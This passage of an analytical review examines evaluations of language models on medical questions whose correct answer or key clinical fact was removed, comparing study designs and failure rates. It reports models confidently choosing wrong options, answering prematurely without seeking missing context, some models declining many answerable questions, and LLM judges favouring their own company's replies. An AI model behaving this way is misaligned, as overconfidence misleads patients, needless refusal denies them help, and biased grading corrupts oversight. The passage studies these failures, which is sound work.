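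Still, a small loss of accuracy doesn't guarantee a small false-abstention rate. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 intact questions right. Under a cautionary prompt, it declines to answer one of those 90, along with five of the ten it would have got wrong. Its accuracy falls by one point, but its false-abstention rate is 6%. For a clinic, those five may be the most useful abstentions, because they replace errors. They also show that the prompt leads the model to abstain when its confidence is low, which can happen because a question is hard or because its answer is missing.

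Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rates at baseline and changed the least, by seven or eight points. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rates under both prompts. Even when explicitly told to abstain unless highly confident, it picked a wrong option on about two thirds of the questions whose correct answer had been removed.

### When the prompt points to the none option

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, by the physician Koyar Afrasyab, reports much lower rates. It tested the reasoning models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash is a smaller model, used instead of Google's flagship because of a request limit.

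The multiple-choice part of the study used the first 100 questions of the MedQA test set. Software deleted the right answer from each question and added "None of the other answers is correct" as the last option. The prompt included a note that one option explicitly stated that the right answer wasn't listed or that information was insufficient, and an instruction to choose this option if it was the most appropriate. The model could reason at length before giving a letter, which a program checked, so the result didn't depend on an LLM judge.

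When the right option was listed, the four models answered between 92% and 96% of the questions correctly. The table shows how often they picked a wrong option after the right one was removed, along with the rates from two further runs. One run used 300 MedQA questions, and the other used 200 questions from MedMCQA, a medical benchmark with shorter questions.

| Model | MedQA, 100 questions | MedQA, 300 questions | MedMCQA, 200 questions |
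|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 15.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 14.3% | 40.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11% | 9.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6% | 7.7% | 25.0% |

Afrasyab describes the test as close to a best case because the prompt draws attention to the none option. That option was right on every question where it appeared, as in the study by Bedi and colleagues, so the low rates don't measure how well the models would tell altered questions from intact ones.

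The differences between the models are also less certain than they appear in the table. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.8 runs from 12% to 27%, and the intervals for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 overlap with it. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the cheapest of the four, did have the lowest rate in all three runs.

The choice of benchmark affected the wrong-pick rate more than the choice of model. Every model's wrong-pick rate was at least twice as high on MedMCQA as on MedQA. The models were also somewhat less accurate on MedMCQA's intact questions, answering 82% to 90% correctly, but GPT-5.5's accuracy fell only a few points between the two benchmarks while its wrong-pick rate nearly tripled. One possible reason is that a short question gives fewer details that rule out a tempting wrong option. Another is that more of the altered questions still had a defensible answer. Neither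 Afrasyab nor Handler and colleagues describe having a clinician check the altered option lists.

Afrasyab ran a fixed set of 50 MedQA questions five times to see how much chance mattered. Each model's rate varied by at most six points between its best and worst run, and the typical variation was one or two points. Choosing other questions from the same exam can change the result more than repeating the test does. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 27% on these 50 questions, compared with 18% on the hundred.

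### Twenty-three models without time to think

The largest comparison so far covers models that answer immediately. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, tested two versions of Jev, ten similar decision systems and eleven ordinary language models, three of them specialized in medicine. To keep the language models from reasoning, the researchers began each reply with "The answer is" and measured how likely each option's label was to come next.

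The researchers replaced the right option with "none of the above", in the same position, on 2,382 questions from four datasets. Only two of the datasets consist of exam questions. MedQA has 252 questions, and the harder MedXpertQA has 130, with ten options each. The other two have 1,000 questions each, drawn from hospital records. In one, the model must choose which of four abdominal conditions a patient has, and in the other it must choose the right diagnosis code. The scores are averages that weight each dataset equally.

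The last column below shows how often each model picked a wrong option once the right one was removed, counting only questions it had answered correctly in their original form.

| Model | Type | Original accuracy | Accuracy after replacement | Wrong picks where originally right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | general | 78.9% | 69.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | general | 82.3% | 65.9% | 29.5% |
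| Jev 1.14 | decision | 77.7% | 66.3% | 29.0% |
| D3-27B | decision | 82.5% | 67.0% | 29.9% |
| Kev-4B | decision | 67.0% | 77.4% | 13.3% |
| Baichuan-M3-235B | medical | 72.1% | 51.1% | 45.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | medical | 59.3% | 4.7% | 94.1% |

Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models. The best decision models and the best general ones did about equally well, each picking a wrong option on a quarter to a third of the questions they had previously got right. Because the averages include the hospital records, the rates on exam questions alone may be higher. In one diagnosis-code question, the patient has severe pneumonia, and removing that code leaves only implausible ones for epilepsy, a skull fracture and a broken leg.

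All three medical models lost at least 21 points, while the eight general models lost between 8 and 17. MedGemma 4B almost never chose "none of the above". Specialized training might teach a model that one of the options is always right, as it is in ordinary exam questions, but three models are too few to establish this.

The gains by the two models that improved, Kev-4B and GLiNER2.5-Decide, are weak evidence that they can spot missing answers. GLiNER2.5-Decide answered only 25% of the original questions correctly, close to what guessing would give. Across the study's 15 datasets, it also changed 72% of its answers when the researchers only reordered the options, so it often seems to choose by position. Choosing by position can produce correct answers in this test because "none of the above" replaces the right answer in the same position. If the right answer was third, a model that picked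 the third option both times would be right both times.

A second experiment gives another reason for doubt. Du and colleagues kept all the original options, including the right one, and added "abstain". Kev-4B declined 24% of these questions and GLiNER2.5-Decide 60%, while most of the stronger models declined fewer than 6%. So the two models that gained from the replaced answers were also among the most likely to decline when a right answer was available.

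This second experiment, on 2,501 questions from six datasets, also tested whether declining helps a model avoid its own errors. The right option was always listed, so every abstention was false in that sense, but declining is still better than picking a wrong option.

With the option to abstain, Jev 1.13 declined 4.5% of the questions. It was right on 75.2% of the rest, compared with 74.9% of the full set without the option. If it had declined only questions it would have got wrong, its accuracy would have risen by about 3.5 points instead of 0.3. The small gain came entirely from dropping harder questions. On the questions it kept, Jev's accuracy fell slightly, from 75.5% without the option to 75.2% with it.

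Kimi-K2.6 used the option far more often, declining 41% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 5.7 points above its original score on the full set, but about 4.7 of those points came from leaving out questions it had found harder.

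## Why do the measured failure rates differ so widely?

Two 2026 studies removed the right answers from MedQA questions and tested models from mostly the same companies. Handler and colleagues found that models picked a wrong answer between 55% and 81% of the time, while Afrasyab, in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, found rates between 6% and 18%.

Afrasyab tested later versions, such as Claude Opus 4.8 instead of 4.7, so progress may explain part of the gap, but differences between the tests probably matter too. DeepSeek R1 picked a wrong option on 78% of the altered MedQA questions in the study by Handler and colleagues, but on only 16% of those that Bedi and colleagues gave it in 2025. DeepSeek may have updated the model in between, but an update is unlikely to have made it that much worse, so most of R1's gap probably comes from the tests.

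| | Bedi and colleagues | Handler and colleagues | Afrasyab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's check of altered questions | kept 68 of 100 | none described | none described |
| How the model declines | picks a lettered none option | enters "null" in a form | picks a lettered none option that the prompt points out |
| Same way to decline on intact questions | no | yes | no |
| Room to reason | step-by-step reasoning | output limit of 5,000 tokens (word pieces) | long reasoning before the answer |
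| Wrong-pick rate | 16–57% | 55–81% | 6–18% |

### Does the altered question still have an answer?

In another invented question, a ten-year-old with no allergies has strep throat, and the options for the most appropriate treatment are amoxicillin, azithromycin, ciprofloxacin and oseltamivir. The answer is amoxicillin. Azithromycin also treats strep throat, but doctors usually keep it for patients allergic to penicillin. Ciprofloxacin is a poor choice for this infection, and oseltamivir treats flu.

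With amoxicillin removed from the list, azithromycin is the most appropriate of the three remaining drugs. A model that picks it has answered the question as worded, but the researcher marks the answer wrong. If the question had asked for the standard first-choice drug, azithromycin would be wrong whether or not amoxicillin was listed.

People who write medical exams deliberately use comparative questions, which ask for the best of the listed options. NBME (2003), which helps run the American medical licensing exam, explains in its guide for question writers that the wrong options are "not totally wrong" but less correct than the answer. In one example, the most likely diagnosis is Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, and a diagram places polymyositis, a muscle disease, just behind it. NCCPA's *Checklist For Writing Multiple-Choice Questions* (2020), for exams that certify physician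 assistants, recommends using words such as "most" or "best" with the phrase "of the following".

Some questions still have a correct answer after their best option is removed. *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) describes one from the test by Bedi and colleagues, about a newborn whose foot turns inward. The condition usually goes away by itself, so the right answer is "Reassurance". If that option is removed and the others are all treatments, "None of the other answers" is clearly right, because no treatment is needed.

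The share of questions that can take a "none of the above" answer varies by subject. When Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort general-knowledge questions, it classified 73% of those in science and mathematics as suitable, but only 50% of those in the social sciences.

Ambiguous questions could explain a good part of the high failure rates, but not all of it. If 32% of the altered MedQA questions in the study by Handler and colleagues still had a defensible answer, the share that Bedi and colleagues dropped, and the models always picked it, Claude Opus 4.7's wrong-pick rate on the other questions would be 72% instead of 81%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's would be 34% instead of 55%. Under the same assumptions, if DeepSeek R1 had failed on 16% of the other questions, as it did in 2025, its overall rate would have been 43%, well below the measured 78%.

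Questions with a defensible listed answer can't explain the low rates, because Afrasyab doesn't describe checking for them either. If 32 of Afrasyab's 100 questions also had a defensible answer, Claude Opus 4.8 would have rejected that answer on at least 14 of them, since it picked only 18 substantive options. Gemini 3.5 Flash would have done so on at least 26. The scoring counts these rejections as successes.

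The wording of the instructions may have determined whether models chose a listed answer to such questions or rejected them all. Handler and colleagues asked for the best answer, or an abstention if no option was appropriate. Azithromycin is the best of the three drugs and arguably appropriate. Afrasyab's added option stated that none of the other answers "is correct", which could lead a model to compare azithromycin with the ideal treatment instead. A model could therefore fail an ambiguous question in one study and pass the same question in the other.

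### How does the model get to decline?

The tests in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* kept the questions fixed and changed only how a model could decline to pick an answer. On average, the eleven models picked a wrong option 38% of the time when "none of these" was a listed option, 57% when only the instructions allowed "none", and 76% when they had to match five questions to a single list of options. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the three rates were 24%, 30% and 70%.

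The null field that Handler and colleagues used is closest to the format in which only the instructions allow "none", and Afrasyab's lettered option is closest to the format that lists "none" as an answer. Those two formats differed by 19 points on average, and by less for strong models, while the two medical studies are almost 60 points apart. The medical studies also gave the model different information about the list in their prompts.

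Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested that difference on 1,118 mathematics questions. They removed the right option and let the model reply "ABSTAIN". They counted only questions the model had answered correctly in all of several earlier runs, so ignorance and lucky guesses explain few of the failures. One version of the prompt gave only the scoring rule of 4 points for a right answer, minus 1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Another also dealt with uncertainty, and a third told the model to abstain if no listed option was valid.

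| Model | Scoring rule only | Uncertainty | No valid option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31% | 33% | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41% | 48% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 65% | 46% |

In mathematics, telling models that the list might have no valid option cut the rate of wrong picks by a third to two thirds, while mentioning uncertainty helped little or not at all. Handler and colleagues' cautionary prompt warned models about uncertainty, while Afrasyab's told them the answer might not be listed. If the effect carries over to medicine, this difference in wording explains part of the gap in failure rates.

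Changing the penalty for a wrong answer had almost no effect. Under the main rule, answering improves the expected score if the model thinks its chance of being right is above one in five. That threshold rises to one in three with a 2-point penalty and falls to one in nine with a half-point penalty. GPT-5 mini's wrong-pick rate was 13% in all three cases, so it either ignored the penalty or was confident in its wrong picks.

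Failure rates also depend on how the option is worded. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) took licensing-exam questions and real cases from a medical journal's quiz and replaced the right answer with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". On the journal cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20%.

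A model that has ruled out every listed treatment knows that none of them is right, so "I don't know" describes its position poorly, although Guo and colleagues treat all three options as equivalent. The journal cases also use a comparative question, "What would you do next?", and the researchers didn't examine how close the wrong options came to the right one. The low rates on these cases may partly reflect reasonable second choices.

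### Would the model have declined anyway?

In the studies by Bedi and colleagues and by Afrasyab, the none option was right wherever it appeared, so a model that always chose it would have had a wrong-pick rate of 0%. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* used the same design in 2024. The researchers didn't give that exam to people, because people would easily spot the pattern. Models that see each question separately can't spot it, but they may still favor or avoid the option.

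In *A Study on the Vulnerability of Test Questions against ChatGPT-based Cheating* (2024), ChatGPT got 77% of questions right when "None of the above" was the correct answer, but only 48% when that option was listed and wrong. This suggests that ChatGPT chose the option too often, so the 77% may overstate how well it notices missing answers.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of what a control adds. Its 194 questions are based on findings from Arctic research papers, and each has five options, including "I abstain from answering". In the altered version, another wrong option replaces the right one, so the number of options stays the same. Software checked that the source paper contradicts each wrong option, because a claim the paper doesn't mention could still be true.

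OpenAI's ChatGPT Astra abstained on 74% of the altered questions and picked a wrong answer on the other 26%, while ChatGPT 5.6 Terra picked a wrong answer on at least 89%. Most of this gap reflects Astra's general tendency to abstain, since it also abstained on 63% of the intact questions, which served as a control, and Terra abstained on none of them. Across all eight models, removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of 5 points. The increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each.

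Lack of knowledge could explain such small increases, since a model that never learned a finding can't recognize that the finding is missing from the options. This explains Astra's result less well. Astra's overall score of 54% implies that it answered about 34% of the intact questions correctly and only 3% wrongly, so it rarely guessed. When the correct answer was removed, it still picked an option 26% of the time, probably mostly on questions it could have answered correctly when they were intact.

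Because Handler and colleagues included such a control, their high rates are easier to interpret than Afrasyab's low ones, apart from the unchecked questions.

### Models, reasoning and familiarity

The two 2026 medical studies have no model in common, so newer training may account for some of the difference. Still, Google's model had the lowest wrong-pick rate in both studies, and Anthropic's had the highest. This would make sense if each company's models had lasting tendencies and the test conditions raised or lowered all their rates together, but with so few companies it could be a coincidence.

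Afrasyab's models could also reason at greater length. Claude Opus 4.8 could use 16,000 tokens for thinking alone, while Handler and colleagues capped the whole output at 5,000. Their answer form put the choice before the rationale, so a model that hadn't reasoned beforehand would choose an option before explaining it. But the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 still had high wrong-pick rates. When Guo and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, their models chose "None of the Above" only 2 to 9 points more often on average.

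The number of wrong options may also have affected the failure rates. Handler and colleagues left four wrong options on each altered question, and Afrasyab left three. Guo and colleagues found that each additional wrong option made models less likely to choose "None of the Above", and that on the journal cases GPT-5.2's abstention fell three to four times as fast as its accuracy. Each extra option also makes it more likely that one of the listed answers is defensible.

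The order of the options probably explains little. When Afrasyab shuffled them on the intact questions, accuracy changed by at most one point for three of the models and rose by four for GPT-5.5. The "none" option always came last on the altered questions, though, so its position could still matter. Wording explains some differences between studies. Llama 3 8B got 32% of altered questions right when Tam and colleagues used "None of the above" and 13% when they used "Answer not found". But Bedi and colleagues used nearly the same wording as Afrasyab, so wording probably doesn't explain the difference between their results.

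Familiarity with MedQA is a weak explanation for the gap, because both 2026 studies used its public questions. Handler and colleagues also found nearly the same rates on less familiar African exam questions.

### Does falling accuracy show pattern matching?

Bedi and colleagues wrote that a drop in accuracy "would suggest reliance on pattern matching rather than reasoning". Their argument has three premises:

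1. The original and altered versions of a question require the same clinical reasoning.
2. A model that reasons through the questions should therefore do equally well on both.
3. All six models did worse on the altered versions.

The conclusion is that the models depend at least partly on recognizing familiar answers. The third premise is what the researchers measured, so the dispute is about the other two.

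The first premise fails for ambiguous questions, such as the one about strep throat. Bedi and colleagues can reply that a clinician removed those, which is a good reply for their study but doesn't apply to unchecked questions. A subtler objection comes from Washington University's advice to teachers, *Writing Assessment Questions*, according to which a "None of the above" option turns a best-answer question into a true-or-false one, because the student has to compare each option with everything that isn't listed. The original question only requires knowing that reassurance is better than a brace, while the altered one requires knowing that a brace is wrong. This extra step is small for the newborn's foot, since anyone who knows that the foot will straighten by itself also knows that a brace is unnecessary, but it is larger when several treatments work.

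The second premise holds only if a model that reasons well also acts on its conclusion. An exam-taker might not, because "none of the above" is rarely the correct answer on exams. Boston University's *Best Practice MCQ* (2025) tells medical question writers to avoid the option. Someone who knows this convention could conclude that the foot needs no treatment, see that this answer isn't listed, and pick the mildest treatment, assuming the examiner wanted one of those listed.

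Exam convention doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because telling models that the list may have no valid option only partly fixed the problem in Kim and Jung's experiment. Wrong-pick rates of 9% to 46% remained on mathematics questions that the models could reliably solve. Models learn exam conventions from patterns in their training text, which a defender of the pattern-matching view could cite. But relying on those patterns is different from being unable to reason about a patient, and only that inability would support the conclusion about clinical reasoning.

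Guo and colleagues reject the idea that pattern matching explains all weak abstention. They propose that models avoid options that give them less authority, which would explain why GPT-5.2 chose "I need assistance" least. Their result shows that something other than medical knowledge matters, because the cases were identical except for the abstention option. But it doesn't rule out pattern matching. "None of the above" is common in exams and "I need assistance" is not, so a model that imitates exams would also choose "None of the above" more often.

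A general reluctance to choose "none" also fits poorly with tests that include a control. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Adding "None of the above" to bird questions that still listed the right answer lowered one model's accuracy from 61% to 56%, because the model sometimes chose the new option wrongly. Accuracy fell much further when the right answer was missing. But on dog pictures whose wrong options had nothing to do with dogs, two models chose "None of the above" almost every time. Their willingness to use the option when no other answer was plausible fits the least-incorrect hypothesis better than a fixed reluctance.

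The strongest evidence for Bedi and colleagues' view is that their two reasoning models lost the least accuracy. But writing out more steps could also help a model check each option separately, whether or not it had been matching patterns before. Their data support the narrower claim that a high score on ordinary questions doesn't carry over to questions without a right answer. Bedi told Dolan that 68 questions from one exam "isn't the full picture" of what the models can do.

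### A test that would separate the causes

A better test would start with several hundred questions, half from MedQA and half newly written and unpublished. Two clinicians would independently read each question with the right answer removed and mark any remaining option they would accept. The researchers would report the ambiguous questions separately.

Each question would appear in an intact version and an altered one. In the altered version, an option verified to be wrong would replace the right one, as in the study by Wilcox and colleagues, so the number of options would provide no clue. Both versions would offer the same way to decline, either a lettered "none" option or a blank field. The prompt would either ask for the best option or warn that the list may have no right answer. Combining these choices gives eight variants of each question. Every model would receive all eight in separate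 conversations, with the same reasoning budget and the options in random order.

The model would also answer each question several times without any options, to show whether it knows the answer. The main comparison would use only questions it gets right every time. With 400 such questions, the margin of error on a wrong-pick rate would be at most about 5 percentage points.

Each explanation predicts a different result:

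| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | Wrong picks are mostly options that a clinician accepted |
| Exam convention | The warning removes most wrong picks and hardly affects intact questions |
| Reluctance to choose "none" | The blank field gets more abstentions than the lettered option, on intact and altered questions alike |
| Lack of knowledge | Wrong picks mostly disappear on questions the model can answer without options |
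| Memory of published questions | Wrong picks are more common on MedQA than on new questions of equal difficulty |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the eight versions would show how much each one contributes. If the model still often chose wrong options after a warning, on new, unambiguous questions that it could answer without options, it would be choosing wrong answers despite knowing the right ones. Neither memorized questions nor exam convention would explain that well.

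## Do models notice when a clinical case lacks a fact they need?

In the tests described so far, the case was complete and the right answer was missing from the list. In a clinic, it is more common for the case to be missing facts, because patients rarely mention everything relevant at once.

### When does a missing fact matter?

Many missing facts make no difference to the conclusion. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, call a case determinable if the conclusion would be the same whatever the missing facts turned out to be. Their example is CHADS₂, a stroke risk score for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A score of two or more means high risk.

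An 80-year-old with heart failure already has two points, so the doctor can stop asking. A second patient has high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, and the doctor doesn't know the patient's age or stroke history. This patient's total could be anything from 1 to 4, so the risk could be low or high. Only the 80-year-old's case is determinable, even though the doctor knows just two of the five facts about that patient and three about the second.

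A case's score is lowest (*S*min) when every missing fact gets the fewest possible points, and highest (*S*max) when every missing fact gets the most. The case is determinable when *S*min ≥ *θ* or *S*max < *θ*, where *θ* is the threshold. Exam questions rarely come with a formula like this, so someone has to judge whether a deleted fact mattered.

### Deleting one fact from an exam question

Machcha and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to remove a key fact from each question in their benchmark, MedAbstain, which uses 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private question bank. The model listed the key facts in each question, chose the one whose absence would most hinder reaching the known answer, and rewrote the question without it.

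Each question has four versions, with or without the fact and with or without an abstention option. All four use the same answer key, so a model is "right" on a question with the fact removed if it still picks the original answer. The table shows MedQA results for six of the models, answering without step-by-step reasoning. The "right" columns come from the versions with no abstention option.

| Model | Right, all facts | Right, fact deleted | Abstains, all facts | Abstains, fact deleted |
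|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 43% | 38% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 48% | 13% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 56% | 3% | 4% |
| Phi-4 | 69% | 54% | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 69% | 0% | 0% |

The deleted facts mattered, since every model became less accurate without them. *MedClarify* (2026) reports a similar loss of accuracy for Llama 3.3 70B after hiding a whole category of information, such as symptoms or laboratory results. But deleting facts barely raised the abstention rate. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on about half of the questions with deleted facts, compared with 38% of the complete ones.

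All four GPT models in the study have an abstention rate of exactly zero in every condition, which may partly reflect how the researchers recorded the answers. One of them, GPT-4.1 nano, got only about a quarter of the MedQA questions right when told to reason step by step. That is close to guessing, and a model guessing among six options would pick the abstention option about one time in six. The prompt also discouraged abstaining, because it told models that exactly one option was correct and asked for their best effort.

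### Measuring uncertainty with conformal prediction

Machcha and colleagues also measured how certain the models were, using conformal prediction. This method turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers designed to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. The set is larger when the model is less certain.

The researchers first need some calibration questions with known answers, for which they used 30% of each dataset. Suppose there are 100 of these, and the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 12% on 90 of them. The method then keeps every option with a probability of at least 12%. Here is what it does with two new dose questions:

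| | 200 mg | 250 mg | 300 mg | 400 mg | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain model | 4% | 8% | 85% | 3% | 300 |
| Uncertain model | 18% | 30% | 45% | 7% | 200, 250, 300 |

A scoring rule called LAC gives each option *y* a score of 1 − *p*(*y*), where *p*(*y*) is its probability. The threshold is the 90th percentile of the right answers' scores on the calibration questions, which is 0.88 in this example. The set contains every option that scores at or below the threshold. The study also used a rule called APS, which adds an option's probability to those of all the options ranked above it. For the uncertain model, 250 mg would score 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75 under APS.

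The study mainly concludes that offering an abstention option increased uncertainty and abstention much more than deleting a fact did. Part of this effect comes simply from adding an option, since a model can't choose an option that isn't listed and an extra option can make the set larger. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-4.1 nano's LAC sets on MedQA always contained every option, so adding the abstention option increased their size from 5 to 6 even though the model was already completely uncertain.

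The strongest models showed the opposite pattern when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4.1's average LAC set on MedQA grew from 1.94 options to 2.05 when the researchers added the abstention option, and to 2.65 when they deleted a fact instead. GPT-4o's average set grew from 2.54 options to 2.95 and 3.08 under the same two changes. The larger sets indicate that both models became less certain when a fact was missing, although neither has any recorded abstentions.

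### Should the model have abstained?

Deleting a fact doesn't always make a question unanswerable, so annotators checked a sample of the questions with a deleted fact. They judged that an expert would defer, ask for more information or order tests in 38 of the 49 they labeled (77.55%). The other 11 could still be answered with confidence. The paper doesn't say whether the annotators were clinicians.

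The evaluation used models from the Qwen family, which abstained on seven of these questions. Five of those abstentions were among the 38 questions where the annotators thought abstaining was right. Precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted, was therefore 71.43% (5 of 7). Recall was 13.16% (5 of 38), so the models answered 33 questions they should have abstained on. Machcha and colleagues take the higher precision as a sign that the models at least rarely abstain without need. But about 78% of the labeled questions warranted abstention, so abstaining on seven of them at random would give a precision of about 78%. The models abstained on 13% of the questions that warranted it and on 18% (two of 11) of those that didn't. Seven abstentions are too few to show that the models did worse than chance, but they are no evidence that the models could tell the two groups apart.

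### Which of two cases is complete?

To avoid the problem of models abstaining too often or too rarely, Watanabe and colleagues make the model choose between two cases. They wrote 120 pairs of short cases based on CHADS₂ and 14 other clinical scores. Both cases in a pair lack some facts, but only one has enough information to determine the answer. The model has to say which one, so guessing would be wrong half the time.

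Without reasoning, five models were wrong on 34% to 43% of the pairs. With reasoning, the errors fell to between 2% and 20%, and GPT-5.5 did best. The researchers then added one more relevant fact to the case that couldn't be settled, without making it possible to settle. The table shows how often three of the models picked the wrong case before and after this change.

| Model | No reasoning, before | No reasoning, after | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, after |
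|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 52.5% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.5% | 52.5% | 12.5% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.2% | 49.2% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

Length doesn't explain this. Adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length instead made models without reasoning less likely to call the case complete. The models seem to treat having more relevant facts as a sign of having enough, which the researchers call factor coverage bias. For GPT-5.5 with reasoning, the effect was small enough to be due to chance.

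This would make a detailed history with one crucial gap riskier for a doctor to give to a model than an obviously sparse one. The test is easier than real use in one respect, because the prompt includes the scoring rules and states that one of the two cases is incomplete.

### Removing the whole vignette

Afrasyab made much larger cuts in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*. In one experiment, Afrasyab deleted the entire patient description, leaving only the final question and its options, and added "There is not enough information to answer this question" as the correct choice. The prompt pointed out this option, as in Afrasyab's answer-removal test.

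| Model | MedQA, 100 questions | MedMCQA, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15% | 89.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | 85.5% |

The percentages show how often each model picked a substantive option. The MedMCQA rates are high because of a flaw in the test, and Afrasyab calls them an artifact. Many MedMCQA questions are short and can be answered without a patient's details. If a question asks which vitamin prevents scurvy, a model that picks vitamin C is right, but the altered answer key marks it wrong. Some of the MedQA failures may have the same cause, since a few of those questions might also be answerable without the vignette.

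On MedQA, the models declined 80% to 90% of the time, far more often than the Qwen models did in MedAbstain. The models were stronger and the prompt more helpful, but the missing information was also easier to notice. A question that asks for the most likely diagnosis without describing a patient is plainly incomplete, whereas a MedAbstain question still reads like a normal case. Afrasyab similarly argues that a fluent question missing one key fact is the hardest kind to catch and the closest to clinical practice.

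### Cutting a patient's message in half

Because patients don't send multiple-choice questions, Afrasyab also used HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the last message in 50 conversations. A reply passed if it acknowledged that something was missing, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question. It failed if it gave a confident, definitive answer.

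With GPT-5.5 as the judge, Claude Opus 4.8 failed 6% of the time, GPT-5.5 14%, Grok 4.3 16% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 28%. In one failure, a user who had given birth six weeks earlier asked for a three-month plan for mild depression, and GPT-5.5 wrote a full plan without asking any questions. In another, Gemini noticed that a question about cocaine broke off in the middle of a word, guessed the rest and answered it. A clinician might accept that reply, because warning someone about cocaine is reasonable however the question ended.

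Automatically cutting messages short produces some odd test cases. Afrasyab audited the 33 different messages behind a sample of 50 replies. Twenty-four ended mid-word, which reveals that they were cut. Fourteen were still answerable, and seven were administrative tasks, such as rewriting a text, where clinical uncertainty is irrelevant.

The bad cuts don't seem to have inflated the failure rate. Of the 50 replies, 28 answered clinical messages that really did lack needed information. The LLM judges failed 21% of those 28 replies, compared with 24% of the whole sample. However, one person did the audit, and that person also designed and funded the study.

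### Who decides whether a reply was careful enough?

To check the judge, Afrasyab had all four models grade every reply, then gave the sample of 50 to two independent clinicians who didn't know which model had written each reply. The table shows the share of these replies that each of them rated appropriate.

| Rater | Appropriate replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
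| Clinician G | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Clinician O | 52% |

All four LLM judges were significantly more lenient than clinician O, while only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than clinician G. The models were overconfident in 16% of replies by GPT-5.5's grades, but in 48% by clinician O's. Even unanimous approval from the LLM judges was unreliable, because clinician O rejected about a quarter of the 31 replies that all four had approved.

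The clinicians agreed on only 74% of the replies. Afrasyab suggests that they may have disagreed about policy, with one doctor wanting a model to ask before it advises and another accepting conditional advice that admits uncertainty. If so, adding more judges won't produce a true failure rate until someone decides which policy the test should enforce.

LLM judges may also favor models from their own company. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges approved an average of 70% of them. GPT-5.5 was lenient with every model, and adjusting for this reduces the gap from 16 points to 11. An 11-point gap for GPT-5.5 alone could be due to chance.

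Across all four companies, the preference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). There are 24 ways to pair four judges with four models, and the real pairing showed the strongest preference. That gives the lowest *p*-value possible in this test, 1/24, but a test with so few pairings can't give strong evidence. It also can't show whether a judge favors its company's models or just a familiar writing style.

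When only the other companies' judges graded GPT-5.5, its failure rate rose from 14% to 30%, and it fell from second best to nearly the worst. Claude Opus 4.8 still had the lowest failure rate and Gemini 3.5 Flash the highest.

### Harmless-looking questions and urgent ones

Physicians had already tagged some HealthBench conversations as lacking context, so Handler and colleagues didn't need to delete anything. They used all 181 of these conversations that seemed low-risk and all 180 that might be urgent. They added 250 conversations with enough context and 250 that called for an uncertain answer.

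The five models answered prematurely in 73% (GPT-5.4) to 96% (DeepSeek R1) of the low-risk conversations that lacked context, and in 5% to 36% of the urgent ones. In one low-risk case, a patient described recurring hand tremors with little other detail, and Grok 3 replied with a long list of possible causes and some interim advice.

Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to signs of danger but overlook missing context when nothing seems alarming. They may be right, but the study graded replies to low-risk and urgent messages by different criteria. A reply to a low-risk message failed if it answered directly without seeking clarification, while a reply to an urgent message failed if it gave advice without suitably directing the patient to urgent care. A model that tells everyone with chest pain to go to the emergency room therefore passes the urgent test without noticing that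 any fact is missing. The baseline prompt also called for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which does little to encourage questions.

The researchers also used 191 adversarial queries from HealthBench Professional, which physicians wrote to push models into unsafe answers. The table shows the rates of premature answers for these queries and for all 861 ordinary conversations. The cautionary prompt told models to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent and to express uncertainty if they lacked information.

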